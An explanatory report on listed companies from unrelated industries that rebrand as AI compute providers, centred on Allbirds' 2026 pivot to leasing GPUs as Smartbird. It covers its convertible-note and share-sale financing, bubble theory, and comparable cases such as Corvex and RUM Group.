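# Non-technology companies that rebrand as AI compute providers, and what they say about an AI bubble

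## AI compute, listed companies and the meaning of a bubble

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A compute provider sells or leases this processing power, or the powered buildings that house the chips. As AI spending grew, some listed companies from unrelated industries announced that they would become compute providers. The shoe company Allbirds did so in April 2026, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Investors had responded similarly to companies that added ".com" to their names in the late 1990s, or "blockchain" in 2017.

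What does a rebranding like this show about the prices investors pay for AI companies in general? If those prices fell a long way, what would happen to the supply of compute, the laboratories that depend on it, and work on AI safety?

### From the chip to the chatbot

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small processors that do similar arithmetic at the same time. Engineers first designed it to draw images for video games, where every pixel needs much the same calculation. The neural networks behind chatbots mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and that work also splits easily into independent pieces. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and each answer it then gives a user takes more GPU time.

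The supply chain starts with the chipmaker, usually Nvidia. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. A data centre owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud company buys the chips, installs them in the building and rents them out. An AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents the chips to train and run its models, and users pay the laboratory by subscription or per use. These roles overlap a good deal, since the largest cloud companies also own data centres and build models.

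Renting out GPUs, by the hour or under longer contracts, is called GPU-as-a-service. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in it, while hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius are among the better-known neoclouds, and all four keep equipment in buildings owned by the same data centre company, according to Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025). Neoclouds' customers include start-ups, research laboratories and ordinary companies that do not want to buy expensive chips, as well as hyperscalers that need capacity quickly. According to the business site Verdict, neoclouds are two to seven times cheaper than hyperscalers. Nvidia both invests in neoclouds and sells to them, so some of its revenue may be money it invested in them.

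Small firms can become AI compute providers. QumulusAI, a company in Georgia, had just over 800 GPUs in three data centres and $10 million in yearly revenue when it applied to list its shares, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cloud computing service provider QumulusAI files for a direct listing* (2025). It found many of its users through a partner, RunPod, which already had a base of developers. Many neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners, so moving into this business from another is normal. Lasting success seems rarer. Built In's *AI's Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* counts more than 100 neoclouds worldwide and only about ten with serious traction in the United States.

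### What remains when the business fails

A company listed on a stock exchange can sell new shares to the public and use them to pay for acquisitions. It can do this for a while even if its products no longer sell. A listed shell is a listed company with little or no remaining business. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, adopted a narrower definition that covers companies with no or nominal operations and hardly any assets apart from cash (Feldman, 2012).

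Private companies want such shells because getting their own listing is slow and costly. In the usual shortcut, described in the SEC's investor bulletin *Reverse Mergers*, the shell acquires a private company, whose owners exchange their shares for a large majority of the shell's shares. The private company's managers normally take over the shell's board, and its business now trades under the shell's listing. Feldman cites an estimate that most of these deals cost less than $1 million, including the price of the shell, compared with at least several million for an initial public offering, the standard way to list. In Iowa State University's *Playing the shell game* (2011), the finance professor Yianni Floros says a reverse merger takes about one month if the company raises private money alongside it, while an offering takes about nine months.

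In *Shell games*, Floros and Sapp (2011) followed 585 shell companies whose shares traded between 2006 and 2008, most of them the remains of failed young businesses or of bankruptcies. Shells that completed a merger gave their shareholders an average three-month return of 48.1% beyond what the market would explain. But most shells lost value while they waited, and only about half found a partner in a given year. An investor who put a dollar into every shell would have lost money on average. A shell must also keep paying for its public reports, and the exchange can remove it if it falls below the required standards.

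A listed company can change its business without a merger partner. It can keep its listing, announce a new plan and sell shares to investors who like the plan.

### Why a small company can multiply in a day

A share price is the price of the latest trade. A company might have 10 million shares, of which insiders hold 9 million and never sell. The remaining million are its float, the shares that outsiders can trade. If buyers push the price from $2 to $14, the company's market value rises by $120 million. Yet even if every share in the float changed hands once at $14, the buyers would have paid only $14 million. Invezz (2025) reported a rise close to this 600% in October 2025 for Galecto, a company with a very small float.

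Pessimists ordinarily push a share's price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. A small float leaves few shares to borrow. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) models a market in which two groups of investors disagree about a share's future payoff and cannot sell short. A is the optimists' estimate of that payoff, B is the pessimists' estimate, and D is the number of tradable shares divided by a measure of how much risk each group will bear.

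- If A − B is larger than D, the optimists buy every share and the price is A − D.
- If A − B is smaller than D, both groups hold shares and the price is (A + B)/2 − D/2.

If A is $10 and B is $4, a small float of D = 2 gives a price of $8. Quadrupling the float to D = 8 lowers the price to $3, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company. At an earlier date in the model, buyers also pay more than their own estimate because they expect a chance to sell later to someone more optimistic.

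The best-known real case is from the dot-com years, when the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public in early 2000. At Palm's new share price, the 95% that 3Com still owned was worth over $23 billion more than 3Com itself (Xiong 2013, *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*). The contradiction was obvious, but few investors could borrow Palm shares to bet that the price would fall. The gap closed over the following months as short selling grew.

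Short sellers can also make a rise steeper. When the price rises, they must put up more money or buy the shares back, and their buying lifts the price further. This happened to GameStop, a video-game retailer, in January 2021. The Conversation reports that its shares rose 92% on one day and 134% on the next.

More shares on the market should lower prices. From November 1999 to April 2000, the value of internet shares that insiders were free to sell rose from $70 billion to over $270 billion, and internet share prices collapsed around that time. Hong and colleagues treat this as support for their model. Xiong, one of the three, later gave more weight to a simpler cause, which was that many of the companies had gone quarter after quarter without earning anything.

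### Measuring the response to an announcement

A share that gains 5% on a day when the whole market gains 5% has probably not responded to any news of its own. An event study is a method that removes the market's part from the return and averages the rest across many companies that made the same type of announcement. What remains for one company on one day is the abnormal return, AR, where R is the share's actual return:

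AR = R − expected R

The cumulative abnormal return, CAR, adds these up over the days around the announcement, which make up the event window:

CAR = the sum of AR over the window

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) describes the usual way to find the expected return. The researcher uses an earlier period of trading, for instance the 120 days before the event window, to estimate how strongly the share tends to move with the market. The researcher excludes the window so that the event cannot distort the estimate.

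A hypothetical mattress maker announces on a Monday that it will rent out GPUs. In the past, its shares moved 1.5% for every 1% move in the market.

| Day | Market return | Expected R | Actual R | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2% | +3% | +60% | +57% |
| Tuesday | −2% | −3% | −10% | −7% |
| CAR | | | | +50% |

Someone who bought just before the announcement gained 44%, however, not 50%, because a share that goes from $100 to $160 and then loses 10% ends at $144. Adding up daily percentages causes little error when they are small, but rebrandings produce very large ones. Ji and Jiang (2023), in *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?*, report an average CAR of −171.69% for one group of companies between the 61st and the 250th trading day after their announcements. A shareholder can't lose more than the whole investment, so that figure shows little more than the direction of the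 change.

MacKinlay also warns that one or two companies can dominate the average in a small sample. His argument that the method measures value assumes that investors are rational, so that prices reflect the effect of an event at once. That assumption is in dispute when a company changes its name, so the CAR measures how strongly buyers responded but not whether they had good reason to.

### Speculative excess and bubbles

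Speculative excess occurs when investors buy because they expect to resell at a higher price, which pushes prices above what expected profits support. It can affect a single company's shares for an afternoon. A bubble is a broad and lasting rise in prices above that level, usually followed by a large fall. Speculative excess in one company's shares may be a symptom of a bubble, but it is not a bubble by itself.

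Economists write the idea as P = F + B, where P is the price, F is the value today of the cash that the owner can expect to receive, and B is the rest. If a share will pay $5 a year for ever and buyers require a return of 10% a year, F is $50. If the share trades at $80, B is $30. Since B pays no cash, buyers will accept it only if they expect it to grow by 10% a year, which requires later buyers to pay more for the share. After ten years B would have to be about $78, while F would still be $50.

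The difficulty is that nobody can observe F. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a recorded conversation between three economists, Jason Furman recalls deciding in April 2017 that Tesla was a bubble, because the market valued it above Ford and General Motors although it made a tiny fraction as many cars. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Xiong avoids the problem by using the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's definition of a bubble, "an upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes", but this can be applied only after the price has collapsed.

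Very occasionally, an asset's fundamental value (F) is plain to see. Between 2005 and 2008, 18 Chinese companies issued put warrants, which gave their holders the right to sell the company's shares at a fixed price. A boom then raised most of the shares so far above that price that the right was almost certainly worthless, but traders kept buying the warrants. Xiong reports that during these periods the average warrant changed hands more than three times a day, and that one warrant's peak price exceeded the most it could ever have paid out.

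AI companies offer no such clear test. Wang and Chen argue that it makes little sense to judge them all together, because a chipmaker with large profits may deserve its valuation while a start-up that resells access to someone else's model does not. In May 2026 they judged AI to be a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. Economists still disagreed in November 2026. Jared Bernstein told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble", and Furman said his view changed from day to day.

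### Prices, borrowing and building

Discussions of an AI bubble often treat share prices, borrowing and construction as one thing, but any of them can be excessive on its own. Suppose a data centre company has no debt, a full building and expected profits that justify a value of $100 million. If investors bid up its shares until the market values it at $500 million, only the share price is excessive.

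Suppose instead that the shares trade at a fair price, and the company borrows $90 million and pays it out as a dividend. The share price falls to a new fair level, and the company has built nothing, but losing one big customer could now bankrupt it. Or suppose the company has no debt and spends spare cash on a second building that no customer wants. Investors notice the mistake and mark the shares down at once, so the only excess is the unneeded building.

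High share prices and heavy spending tend to occur together, since high prices make it easy to raise money and companies spend what they raise, though the balance between them varies. The fund manager Capital Group recalls that in the dot-com years WorldCom borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, while Pets.com raised large sums for a service with unproven demand.

Concern about debt in the AI boom has grown. In January 2026 the data firm Haver Analytics saw pockets of debt behind AI construction but no general excess of borrowing, because large companies were paying for much of the construction with their own cash. By November Bernstein counted debt as an added worry that had hardly existed when he began writing about an AI bubble in October 2025. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises an essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma, who goes further. He sees excess in prices, borrowing and investment,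 and in how much of their money people already hold in AI shares. According to the summary, hidden debts, such as leases that companies keep off their balance sheets, are likely to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years.

When prices fall, shareholders bear the loss if shares were overpriced, and lenders share it if companies borrowed too much, but surplus buildings and chips can still be used. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, a theoretical paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an economy in which a period of overpricing finances productive capacity that outlasts it. In its model, the lasting gain arrives only if the overpricing is strong and long enough for investment to pass a certain threshold before optimism fades.

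## Allbirds: from shoes to rented AI chips

Allbirds started in 2015 and became known for wool shoes, which it sold mostly through its own website and stores. When it listed its shares in 2021, investors valued it at about $4 billion. By the end of 2025 it had accumulated losses of $562 million, according to Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it published in August 2026 under its new name. Sales from the shoe business fell from $71.8 million in the first half of 2025 to $41.5 million in 2026 up to 9 June, when a new owner took over.

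That owner is an affiliate of American Exchange Group, which agreed in March 2026 to pay $39 million, about 1% of the 2021 valuation, for the brand, the unsold shoes and related assets. Adjustments brought the final price to $40.7 million, of which $19.7 million went to repay a lender. The new owner planned to keep selling Allbirds shoes, but the listed company is no longer involved. It kept its Nasdaq listing, its shareholders, some cash and a few property leases.

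The remaining company was close to a listed shell. In its August report, it ticked a box stating that it was not a shell company. It had started a new business by then, but cash still made up about four-fifths of its assets.

### The announcement of 15 April

Just over two weeks after agreeing to sell its shoe business, Allbirds (2026) announced that it would move into AI compute and expected to rename itself NewBird AI. An institutional investor had signed an agreement for a "$50 million convertible financing facility", a series of loans that the investor can exchange for shares. The company would use the first of the money to buy GPUs and lease them out long-term, and it hoped eventually to become a neocloud.

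The company argued that demand for compute had outgrown supply. Buyers were waiting longer for the best GPUs, North American data centres had hardly any empty space, and customers had already committed to all the capacity due to open by mid-2026.

The shares reached $24.31 and closed at $16.99, up 582% from $2.49 the day before. Allbirds had about 8.8 million shares, so the company's market value rose from roughly $22 million to $149 million in a day. The float was small because only 6.2 million of those shares were of the class traded on Nasdaq. Smartbird later warned investors that its share price might move because of speculation, a limited float, short sellers buying back shares and social media, regardless of how the business performed.

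The $127 million increase is hard to justify by the money behind the plan. The announcement gave a figure of $50 million. According to Allbirds' *Form 8-K/A* (2026), an amended SEC filing made a few days later, the initial plan was for $5.25 million, with $3.25 million paid at once and $2 million after a shareholder vote. The investor could choose whether to lend the other $44.75 million, which the announcement had not explained.

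Allbirds described the business more cautiously to the regulator, saying it was "investigating potential opportunities in the computing infrastructure market" and calling the GPUs "Electronics Assets".

On 15 April, Allbirds had no compute customer and no experience of the business, much like Long Blockchain, the iced-tea company that renamed itself in 2017. A buyer who valued Allbirds on its future profits, rather than on the size of its first loan, had little to base a forecast on except the general demand for GPUs.

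### How the convertible notes work

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares in the borrowing company. In an ordinary note, the two sides fix the exchange price at the start. If that price is $3, a lender with a $1 million note can take 333,333 shares. The lender will do this if the shares trade well above $3, and otherwise will wait for repayment.

The conversion price of the Allbirds notes can fall with the share price. The notes last two years and carry 12% interest, which the company can pay in cash or, under certain conditions, in new shares. The investor pays $95 for every $100 of debt. The investor also has a claim on the GPUs and, since the sale of the shoe business, on everything else the company owns, so it would be paid before ordinary creditors in a bankruptcy.

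The investor can convert at the lower of two prices:

- **120% of a reference price.** The reference price is the closing bid (the best price on offer from buyers at the end of the day) from one of two dates, whichever bid is lower. One date is just before Allbirds first filed its papers for the shareholder vote, and the other is just before the investor bought the notes in question.
- **93% of the lowest daily average price** in the ten trading days before the conversion.

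Allbirds filed the papers for the vote on 14 April, before the shares jumped, so the reference price stayed near $2.49 however high the shares went afterwards. If we assume for simplicity that the bid was $2.50, the conversion price can never be more than $3.

The table shows what happens when the investor converts $1 million of notes after ten days of steady prices. The last column assumes the company has 11.81 million shares beforehand, as it did in August.

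| Share price | Conversion price | New shares | Market value of new shares | Investor's part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17.00 | $3.00 | 333,333 | $5.67 million | 2.7% |
| $2.14 | $1.99 | 502,462 | $1.08 million | 4.1% |
| $1.00 | $0.93 | 1,075,269 | $1.08 million | 8.3% |

At a share price of $17, the investor receives shares worth $5.67 million for a note that cost it $950,000. The other shareholders pay for this gain, because the company issues more than five times as many shares as the 59,000 or so it could have sold on the market to raise the same $1 million.

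At a share price of $2.14, the investor still receives $1.08 million of shares for its $950,000. That is a gain of about 13% on top of the interest, if it can sell the shares without pushing the price down. With a fixed conversion price of $3, the shares would have been worth only $713,000, so the investor would have kept the loan instead of converting it.

The company owes the investor a sum of money, and each share covers less of it as the price falls, so the company has to issue more shares. At $1 it has to issue more than three times as many as at $17 to cancel the same debt. The new shares reduce the part of the company that existing shareholders own, which is called dilution. Dilution is greatest when the price is low, although existing shareholders give away the most money when it is high.

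Conversions can also push the share price down, because an investor who converts and sells adds to the supply of shares. If this lowers the daily average price, the next conversion happens at a lower price and produces more shares, which the investor can also sell. Critics call this "death spiral" financing.

Smartbird's shares would be vulnerable to it. About 129,000 shares traded on 28 October 2026, according to Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*, a page on a financial data site. At that pace, the 502,462 shares from a $1 million conversion would equal almost four days of trading.

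The contract slows the investor's conversions only by limiting its stake to 4.99% of the traded class of shares at any time. The investor can raise this limit to 9.99% with 61 days' notice. At August's share count, the lower limit allowed about 489,000 shares, slightly fewer than a $1 million conversion at $2.14 would produce, so the investor would have to convert in two steps and sell some shares in between. The limit doesn't cap the total number of shares the investor can receive over time.

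The terms become harsher if the company defaults, for instance by missing a payment or losing its stock exchange listing. The investor can then add 25% to the debt and convert it to shares at 85% of the lowest daily average price in fifteen days. If the share price stayed at $2.14, a $1 million note would turn into about 687,000 shares worth $1.47 million.

For two years, the investor can also take at least 55% of certain future fundraisings on the same terms as other investors. It can appoint the company's chief operating officer too. Smartbird acknowledged in August that these rights might put off other investors.

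This does not mean the investor made a large profit. Allbirds sold the first note on 19 April, four days after the jump, and had told shareholders that conversion needed their approval at a meeting planned for 18 May. The accounts to 30 June record no conversions. At $17 a share, the $3.25 million note would have converted into shares worth more than $18 million, but Smartbird valued the note at $3.4 million on 30 June.

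### From $100 million to $8 million

In June the company and the investor raised the limit on the notes from $50 million to $100 million. Smartbird (2026) said it had "strengthened its balance sheet" by increasing the facility. The press reported the higher limit as money the company already had. Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, wrote that the company was "doubling its financing to $100 million".

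By 30 June the investor had bought notes with a face value of $8.25 million, and Smartbird reported $8.2 million of convertible debt. After the discount and fees, the company had received about $7.3 million in cash. The remaining $91.75 million was "solely at the option of the holders", so raising the loan's limit had added nothing to the balance sheet. Smartbird warned shareholders not to assume that it would receive this money, and said the money invested so far would very likely not fund its plans for long.

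The option is valuable to the investor because, under the April terms, it can buy more notes if the shares rise and convert them at no more than about $3, or keep its money if the business disappoints. The company has no such choice, so it can't rely on the facility in bad times, when the investor is least likely to lend.

Converting the full $100 million of notes at a share price of $2.14 would create about 50 million new shares, more than four times as many as existed in August. The investor would receive them in stages because of the ownership limit, but the earlier shareholders would end up with less than a fifth of the company.

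Only part of the $8.25 million paid for GPUs. The first note financed a GPU purchase of about $2.8 million. The second note provided $5 million for working capital and general corporate purposes, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in June.

### Selling new shares into the market

The company raised about twice as much through an at-the-market offering, which drew less notice. In this kind of offering, a company gradually sells new shares at the current market price and can stop whenever it likes. A broker sells the shares in ordinary trading, so buyers usually don't know that they come from the company.

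On 28 April, thirteen days after the announcement, Allbirds signed an agreement for such an offering with Chardan Capital Markets, the broker that had arranged the convertible notes. Allbirds could sell up to $50 million of shares at first, and up to $98.1 million from June. The programme replaced one set up with another broker in 2025, under which Allbirds had sold no shares in the first half of either year.

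By 30 June Smartbird had sold 2,590,758 shares for $15.4 million after costs, an average of $5.96 each. It did not publish the date or price of each sale. Since the average is so far below $16.99, it must have sold most of the shares after the price had fallen a long way. The total number of shares hardly changed between 30 June and 10 August, so the selling had apparently stopped by July.

| Source of money | Limit or agreed price | Received by 30 June 2026 |
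|---|---|---|
| Convertible notes | $100 million | about $7.3 million after discount and fees |
| At-the-market offering | $98.1 million | $15.4 million after costs |
| Sale of the shoe business | $39 million | $40.7 million, including $3 million held in escrow |

At the old price of $2.49, the same number of shares would have brought in about $6.5 million. The excitement therefore brought the company about $9 million more from buyers of the new shares, a large sum for a business valued at $22 million before the announcement. An investor who paid $5.96 and held until late October had lost about 60%, even after the dividend described below.

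The jump in price had consequences even though most of it soon disappeared. In its first-quarter accounts, the company disclosed substantial doubt about whether it could survive another year. It withdrew the warning in August, citing the shoe sale, the notes, the new shares, cost cuts and the AI strategy.

The new shares may also have helped lower the price, as the model by Hong and colleagues would predict. Together with shares the company gave to staff, they increased the number of shares in the traded class by almost half between the end of March and the end of June. But enthusiasm was probably fading at the same time, and the accounts don't show how much each effect contributed.

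### One lease

Allbirds' compute business began on 19 April with a single transaction. An Allbirds subsidiary agreed to buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and lease them for three years to a subsidiary of QumulusAI, the small provider in Georgia. Allbirds valued the lease at about $2.75 million.

According to Smartbird's August report, QumulusAI pays about $87,000 a month for 30 months and about $156,000 a month for the last six. It can then buy the servers for roughly $0.1 million, which would bring its total payments to about $3.7 million for equipment that cost $2.8 million.

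This is closer to lending than to running a cloud. In April Allbirds expected customers to bear nearly all the costs of operating and maintaining the equipment. Smartbird financed the servers and collects instalments from QumulusAI, which uses them and will probably own them in the end. Smartbird's main risk is that QumulusAI stops paying.

The accounting makes the business look bigger than it is. Because the lease resembles a sale on credit, Smartbird recorded the full $2.8 million value of the servers as revenue in the second quarter, along with an equal cost. It earned $79,000 from the lease that quarter, all of it interest, while its selling and administrative expenses were $10.7 million.

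The payments return about 17% a year on the cost of the servers. The notes that financed the servers cost the company about 15% a year, including the discount but not the fees or the value of the conversion right. On $2.8 million, the difference of two percentage points is worth less than $60,000 a year. This is a respectable first deal for a leasing company with a handful of staff, but it could not cover the costs of a listed company.

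The filings also do not reveal who is behind the loan. In the body of its April filing, Allbirds called the noteholder "an institutional investor" and named QumulusAI as the customer. Smartbird's August report names neither the investor nor the customer. Neither document reports any link between the investor and QumulusAI, so they give no grounds for saying that the same investor finances both companies.

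### Smartbird's plan

The company dropped the name NewBird AI before formally adopting it. In June it became Smartbird and appointed Nadia Carlsten as chief executive, replacing Joseph Vernachio, who had run the shoe business. It also stopped being a public benefit corporation, a legal form that had committed Allbirds to environmental conservation alongside profit.

The company also changed its plan, from a long-term aim in April of offering GPU-as-a-service on its own cloud platform to offering private clusters by August. These are groups of linked servers reserved for one customer. Smartbird would buy the equipment, install it in rented data centre space, run it and eventually replace it. Customers would sign up for several months to five years and pay a fixed price however much they used. The company had no plans to rent out GPUs by the hour.

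Smartbird (2026) described its intended customers as organisations that want more control over their AI infrastructure, including those in health care, pharmaceuticals, financial services and the public sector. The idea is reasonable, because a hospital group or a medium-sized bank may not want to put sensitive data on a shared cloud but may lack the people to run its own GPUs. Smartbird intends to buy equipment only after a customer has ordered it, which reduces the risk of owning expensive chips that nobody wants.

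The experience of Smartbird's leaders also counts in the plan's favour. The company credited Carlsten with a background in supercomputing and in "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that a country or organisation keeps under its own control. In August it nominated as directors Dan Kasun, who had spent 18 years at Microsoft and 11 at Amazon's cloud business, and Elizabeth Mora, a former chief financial officer of Harvard University. Carlsten (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders from Smartbird CEO Nadia Carlsten*, called the change "a rare opportunity to build a new company".

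Carlsten has a large financial stake in its success. Her appointment gave her the right to about 1.5 million shares, equal to 13% of the number outstanding at the end of June. She received a sixth of them at once and will receive the rest over four years if she stays.

Sceptics could point to how little the company had in place. Constantin reported in June that it had no customers or data centres. This was slightly unfair, since QumulusAI was already leasing servers from it, but QumulusAI was still its only customer at the end of that month. Smartbird's property and equipment was valued at zero in its accounts for 30 June, because the leased servers were recorded as money owed by QumulusAI. The company also admitted that its workforce had limited experience of AI infrastructure and that many competitors could buy equipment more cheaply.

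Scale may be the hardest problem. By Smartbird's own measure, which excludes interest and pay in shares, its operating loss was $8.7 million in the second quarter. Some of that went on lawyers and other costs of the change. If the normal rate is half as much, or about $17 million a year, Smartbird would need about $100 million of leased equipment to cover it at the return on the QumulusAI lease, before paying interest on any money borrowed to buy the equipment. Managed clusters might earn more per dollar of equipment than a simple lease, but they would need more staff.

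Smartbird had $37.4 million in cash at the end of June. That was enough to serve a few early customers, and ordering equipment only on demand would make it last longer. To grow much beyond those customers, the company would have to borrow, sell more shares or persuade customers to pay in advance. It would be asking hospitals and banks to sign contracts of up to five years with a supplier that might run out of money.

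Two smaller events over the summer are harder to interpret. In July, Smartbird announced in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that it was replacing its auditor, Deloitte, with BPM after a competitive process. In August, Smartbird (2026) notified the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report by the 14 August deadline, and it filed a few days late. These could both have innocent explanations, because Smartbird had just sold its whole business. It had less need of a large auditor, and its accounts for that quarter were unusually complicated.

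### What shareholders gained and lost

In August the board declared a special dividend of $0.31 a share for people who held shares on 25 June. The money came from the sale of the shoe business. The dividend totaled about $3.6 million, roughly a sixth of what was left of the sale price after the company repaid its lender. The company kept most of the rest to support the new plan.

Equibles reports that the shares closed at $2.14 on 28 October, 14% below their price before the announcement, but most of the difference is the dividend. A shareholder who bought at $2.49 on 14 April and held had $2.45 in shares and cash, a loss of about 2%. Someone who bought the next day and also received the dividend had lost 86% if they paid the closing price of $16.99, or 90% if they paid the day's high of $24.31.

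The company's market value was $25.3 million in October, about $3 million more than before the announcement. It was higher even though the share price was lower, because there were about 35% more shares. New investors had put in $15.4 million through the at-the-market offering alone, so the increase does not show that the AI business had created value.

By October, investors were paying little for Smartbird's AI plan. The company's assets exceeded its debts by $22.5 million on 30 June. Subtracting the dividend leaves about $19 million, and the company will have spent more since then. Investors were therefore valuing the plan, the listing and the new management at perhaps $6 million or somewhat more, compared with the $127 million they had added to the company's value in one day in April.

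Smartbird's market value may have fallen further, but the evidence is weak. Insider Monkey's page *Smartbird Inc. (BIRD)*, which lists insiders' filings up to 2 December, puts it at $12.6 million, half the October figure. The page gives no date or number of shares for this estimate, and it still describes Smartbird as a shoemaker.

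## Telling a new name from a new business

Allbirds owned no GPUs when it announced its move into AI compute. Other companies from unrelated industries have entered the business by merging with a provider that already had chips and customers. Bitcoin miners usually had no suitable chips, but they controlled large electricity supplies, which can be harder to get than chips. Journalists call all these moves pivots, although the companies start from different positions.

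### Three ways in

Some companies begin with little more than a new name, a stock exchange listing, a plan to buy GPUs, and perhaps some cash from selling an old business.

Other companies combine with a compute provider that is already operating. A listed shell usually uses a reverse merger, while a healthier company can buy the provider. Either way, investors can examine the provider's customers and accounts, though the listed company may still have paid too much.

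A company can also convert property that AI companies need. New grid connections take three to five years in most of the United States, according to *Z Squared CEO to Shareholders* (Halabu, 2026), a letter from the head of a cryptocurrency miner that is moving into AI. A mining site that already has power may therefore be worth more to an AI company than the machines inside it. A site's power capacity is usually measured in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is enough for about 750 homes or a hundred densely packed AI servers.

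A company whose name change looks empty at first can still build a real business later. Riot Blockchain became a popular example of an empty name change in 2017, but it later built very large bitcoin mines.

### What to check

Six kinds of evidence help show how far a company has got in building an AI compute business. Each has a weaker version that looks similar in a press release.

| Test | Strong evidence | Weaker evidence |
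|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Installed and rented out | Ordered, or in a budget |
| Power | Flowing at the site today | "Targeted" or "in the pipeline" |
| Contracts | Signed take-or-pay contracts | Reservations and expected signings |
| Customers | Several, with profits of their own | One start-up that needs to raise more money |
| Revenue | Compute revenue in the accounts | Total contract value, or a forecast yearly rate |
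| Funds | Prepayments, profits, or loans that match the contracts | Share sales, or loans that the lender may refuse to make |

An order for GPUs is weak evidence of a new business. In September 2023 Lotus, a Chinese company best known for the seasoning monosodium glutamate, ordered 330 GPU servers for 693 million yuan. Weeks later the United States extended its export controls to the type of Nvidia chip in those servers, so the order alone was a poor guide to how many Lotus would run.

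A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay for agreed capacity even if it goes unused, but usually only once the provider has that capacity ready. The contract's value also depends on whether the customer can keep paying. A large, profitable technology company will probably still be paying in ten years, but a start-up may stop if it can't raise its next round of venture capital.

Revenue figures need the most care, because two companies could report the same annualised recurring revenue (ARR) when one already collects the money and the other still needs a building. ARR normally means one month's regular revenue multiplied by twelve. Corvex, a GPU cloud company, counts only contracts on "live compute", meaning GPUs that are already running. On its August results call, Corvex (2026) described even this as an operating metric rather than a financial measure. Axe Compute's *Second Quarter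 2026 Earnings Presentation* (2026) uses the monthly revenue the company would have after fully deploying every signed contract. In a July forecast, QumulusAI also included expected renewals and contracts it had not yet signed.

Total revenue can mislead too. Hyperscale Data (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $44.8 million, up 84% from a year earlier. It calls itself an AI data centre company, but it used to be Ault Alliance, a holding company with interests ranging from electronics to bitcoin mining. An investor would need to see the AI revenue separately to judge the conversion.

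### Acquiring a business that already works

Movano, a listed company that made a health-tracking ring for women, completed a merger with the private company Corvex on 19 March 2026, took Corvex's name and became a GPU cloud. By 14 August, contracts on its running GPUs were worth about $22 million a year, according to Corvex (2026). The business is small, but it has equipment in use and customers under contract. Its growth since 2025 can't be measured from the listed company's accounts because the earlier figures cover only the health business.

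RUM Group, which until recently was the video platform Rumble, is much larger. On 17 June 2026 it bought about 85% of Northern Data, a German company with GPUs and data centres, and by the end of September it owned about 98%. *What Does Quake AI Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports from the company's accounts that the resulting cloud division, Quake AI, earned $68.2 million from AI compute and related services in the third quarter, or 71% of the group's $96.6 million revenue.

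RUM Group bought this revenue rather than building it up. Quake AI earned about $0.72 million a day from the purchase to the end of June and about $0.74 million a day in the following quarter, so it has hardly grown under its new owner.

Whether the business makes money depends on whether depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete, is included. This cost matters a great deal for a company that owns GPUs. Quake AI reported a quarterly profit of $22.5 million before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. In the same quarter, the group recorded $57.7 million of depreciation on its property and equipment. Some of this belonged to the video platform, but the cloud division would probably have made a loss after deducting its own share. The whole group lost $89.9 million.

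RUM Group paid for Northern Data with new shares, rights to further shares and a €317.5 million debt, due in 2031, to the cryptocurrency company Tether. The payment was worth about $1.5 billion, and RUM Group acquired property and equipment worth $887 million. A company whose shares trade at a high price can use them to buy a real business, so owning one doesn't prove that the share price was reasonable. If investors overvalued RUM Group, Northern Data's sellers accepted overvalued shares for working data centres.

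### A name and a plan

Axe Compute changed direction twice in a few months before taking its present name. As Predictive Oncology, it worked on cancer drug discovery. In autumn 2025 it began accumulating digital tokens issued by Aethir, a network that rents out GPUs owned by others, and in December it became Axe Compute.

The company says it has signed contracts, but it seems to have earned very little from them by the summer. *Axe Compute (NASDAQ:AGPU) Releases Earnings Results* (Griffin, 2026) gives a loss of $0.87 a share for the second quarter and a net margin of about −470,000%, or a loss of around $4,700 for every dollar of revenue. The loss may include falls in the value of the company's tokens, and margins on financial data sites often cover a full year, so the figure may miss a recent improvement. Still, revenue must have been tiny to produce such a margin.

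Z Squared is harder to classify. It mined Dogecoin and Litecoin, and went public by merging with Coeptis Therapeutics, a small drug developer. Its shares began trading under the new name in April 2026. It plans to own powered buildings and rent space to neoclouds, which would bring their own GPUs, so not having GPUs doesn't count against it, and power matters most.

In July, Halabu agreed to buy a site in Arkansas with about 8 MW in operation. It aims for 50 MW there and eventually 150 MW, and for 100 MW across several sites in its first phase. In August it had no paying AI tenant. It told shareholders "We have not earned anything yet" and listed a first tenant among the things they should judge it by.

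Z Squared is still a miner that may build a data centre business, and its financing is cautious in some ways. It had $15.5 million in cash and no debt at the end of June. It is paying for the Arkansas site with $5 million of preferred shares, which can convert into ordinary shares, and up to $20 million more if the site reaches certain power targets. The seller therefore shares the risk that the power never arrives. But the company had also raised $15.4 million in one quarter by selling new shares, and it says the full plan will need more capital.

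### How a signed contract becomes revenue

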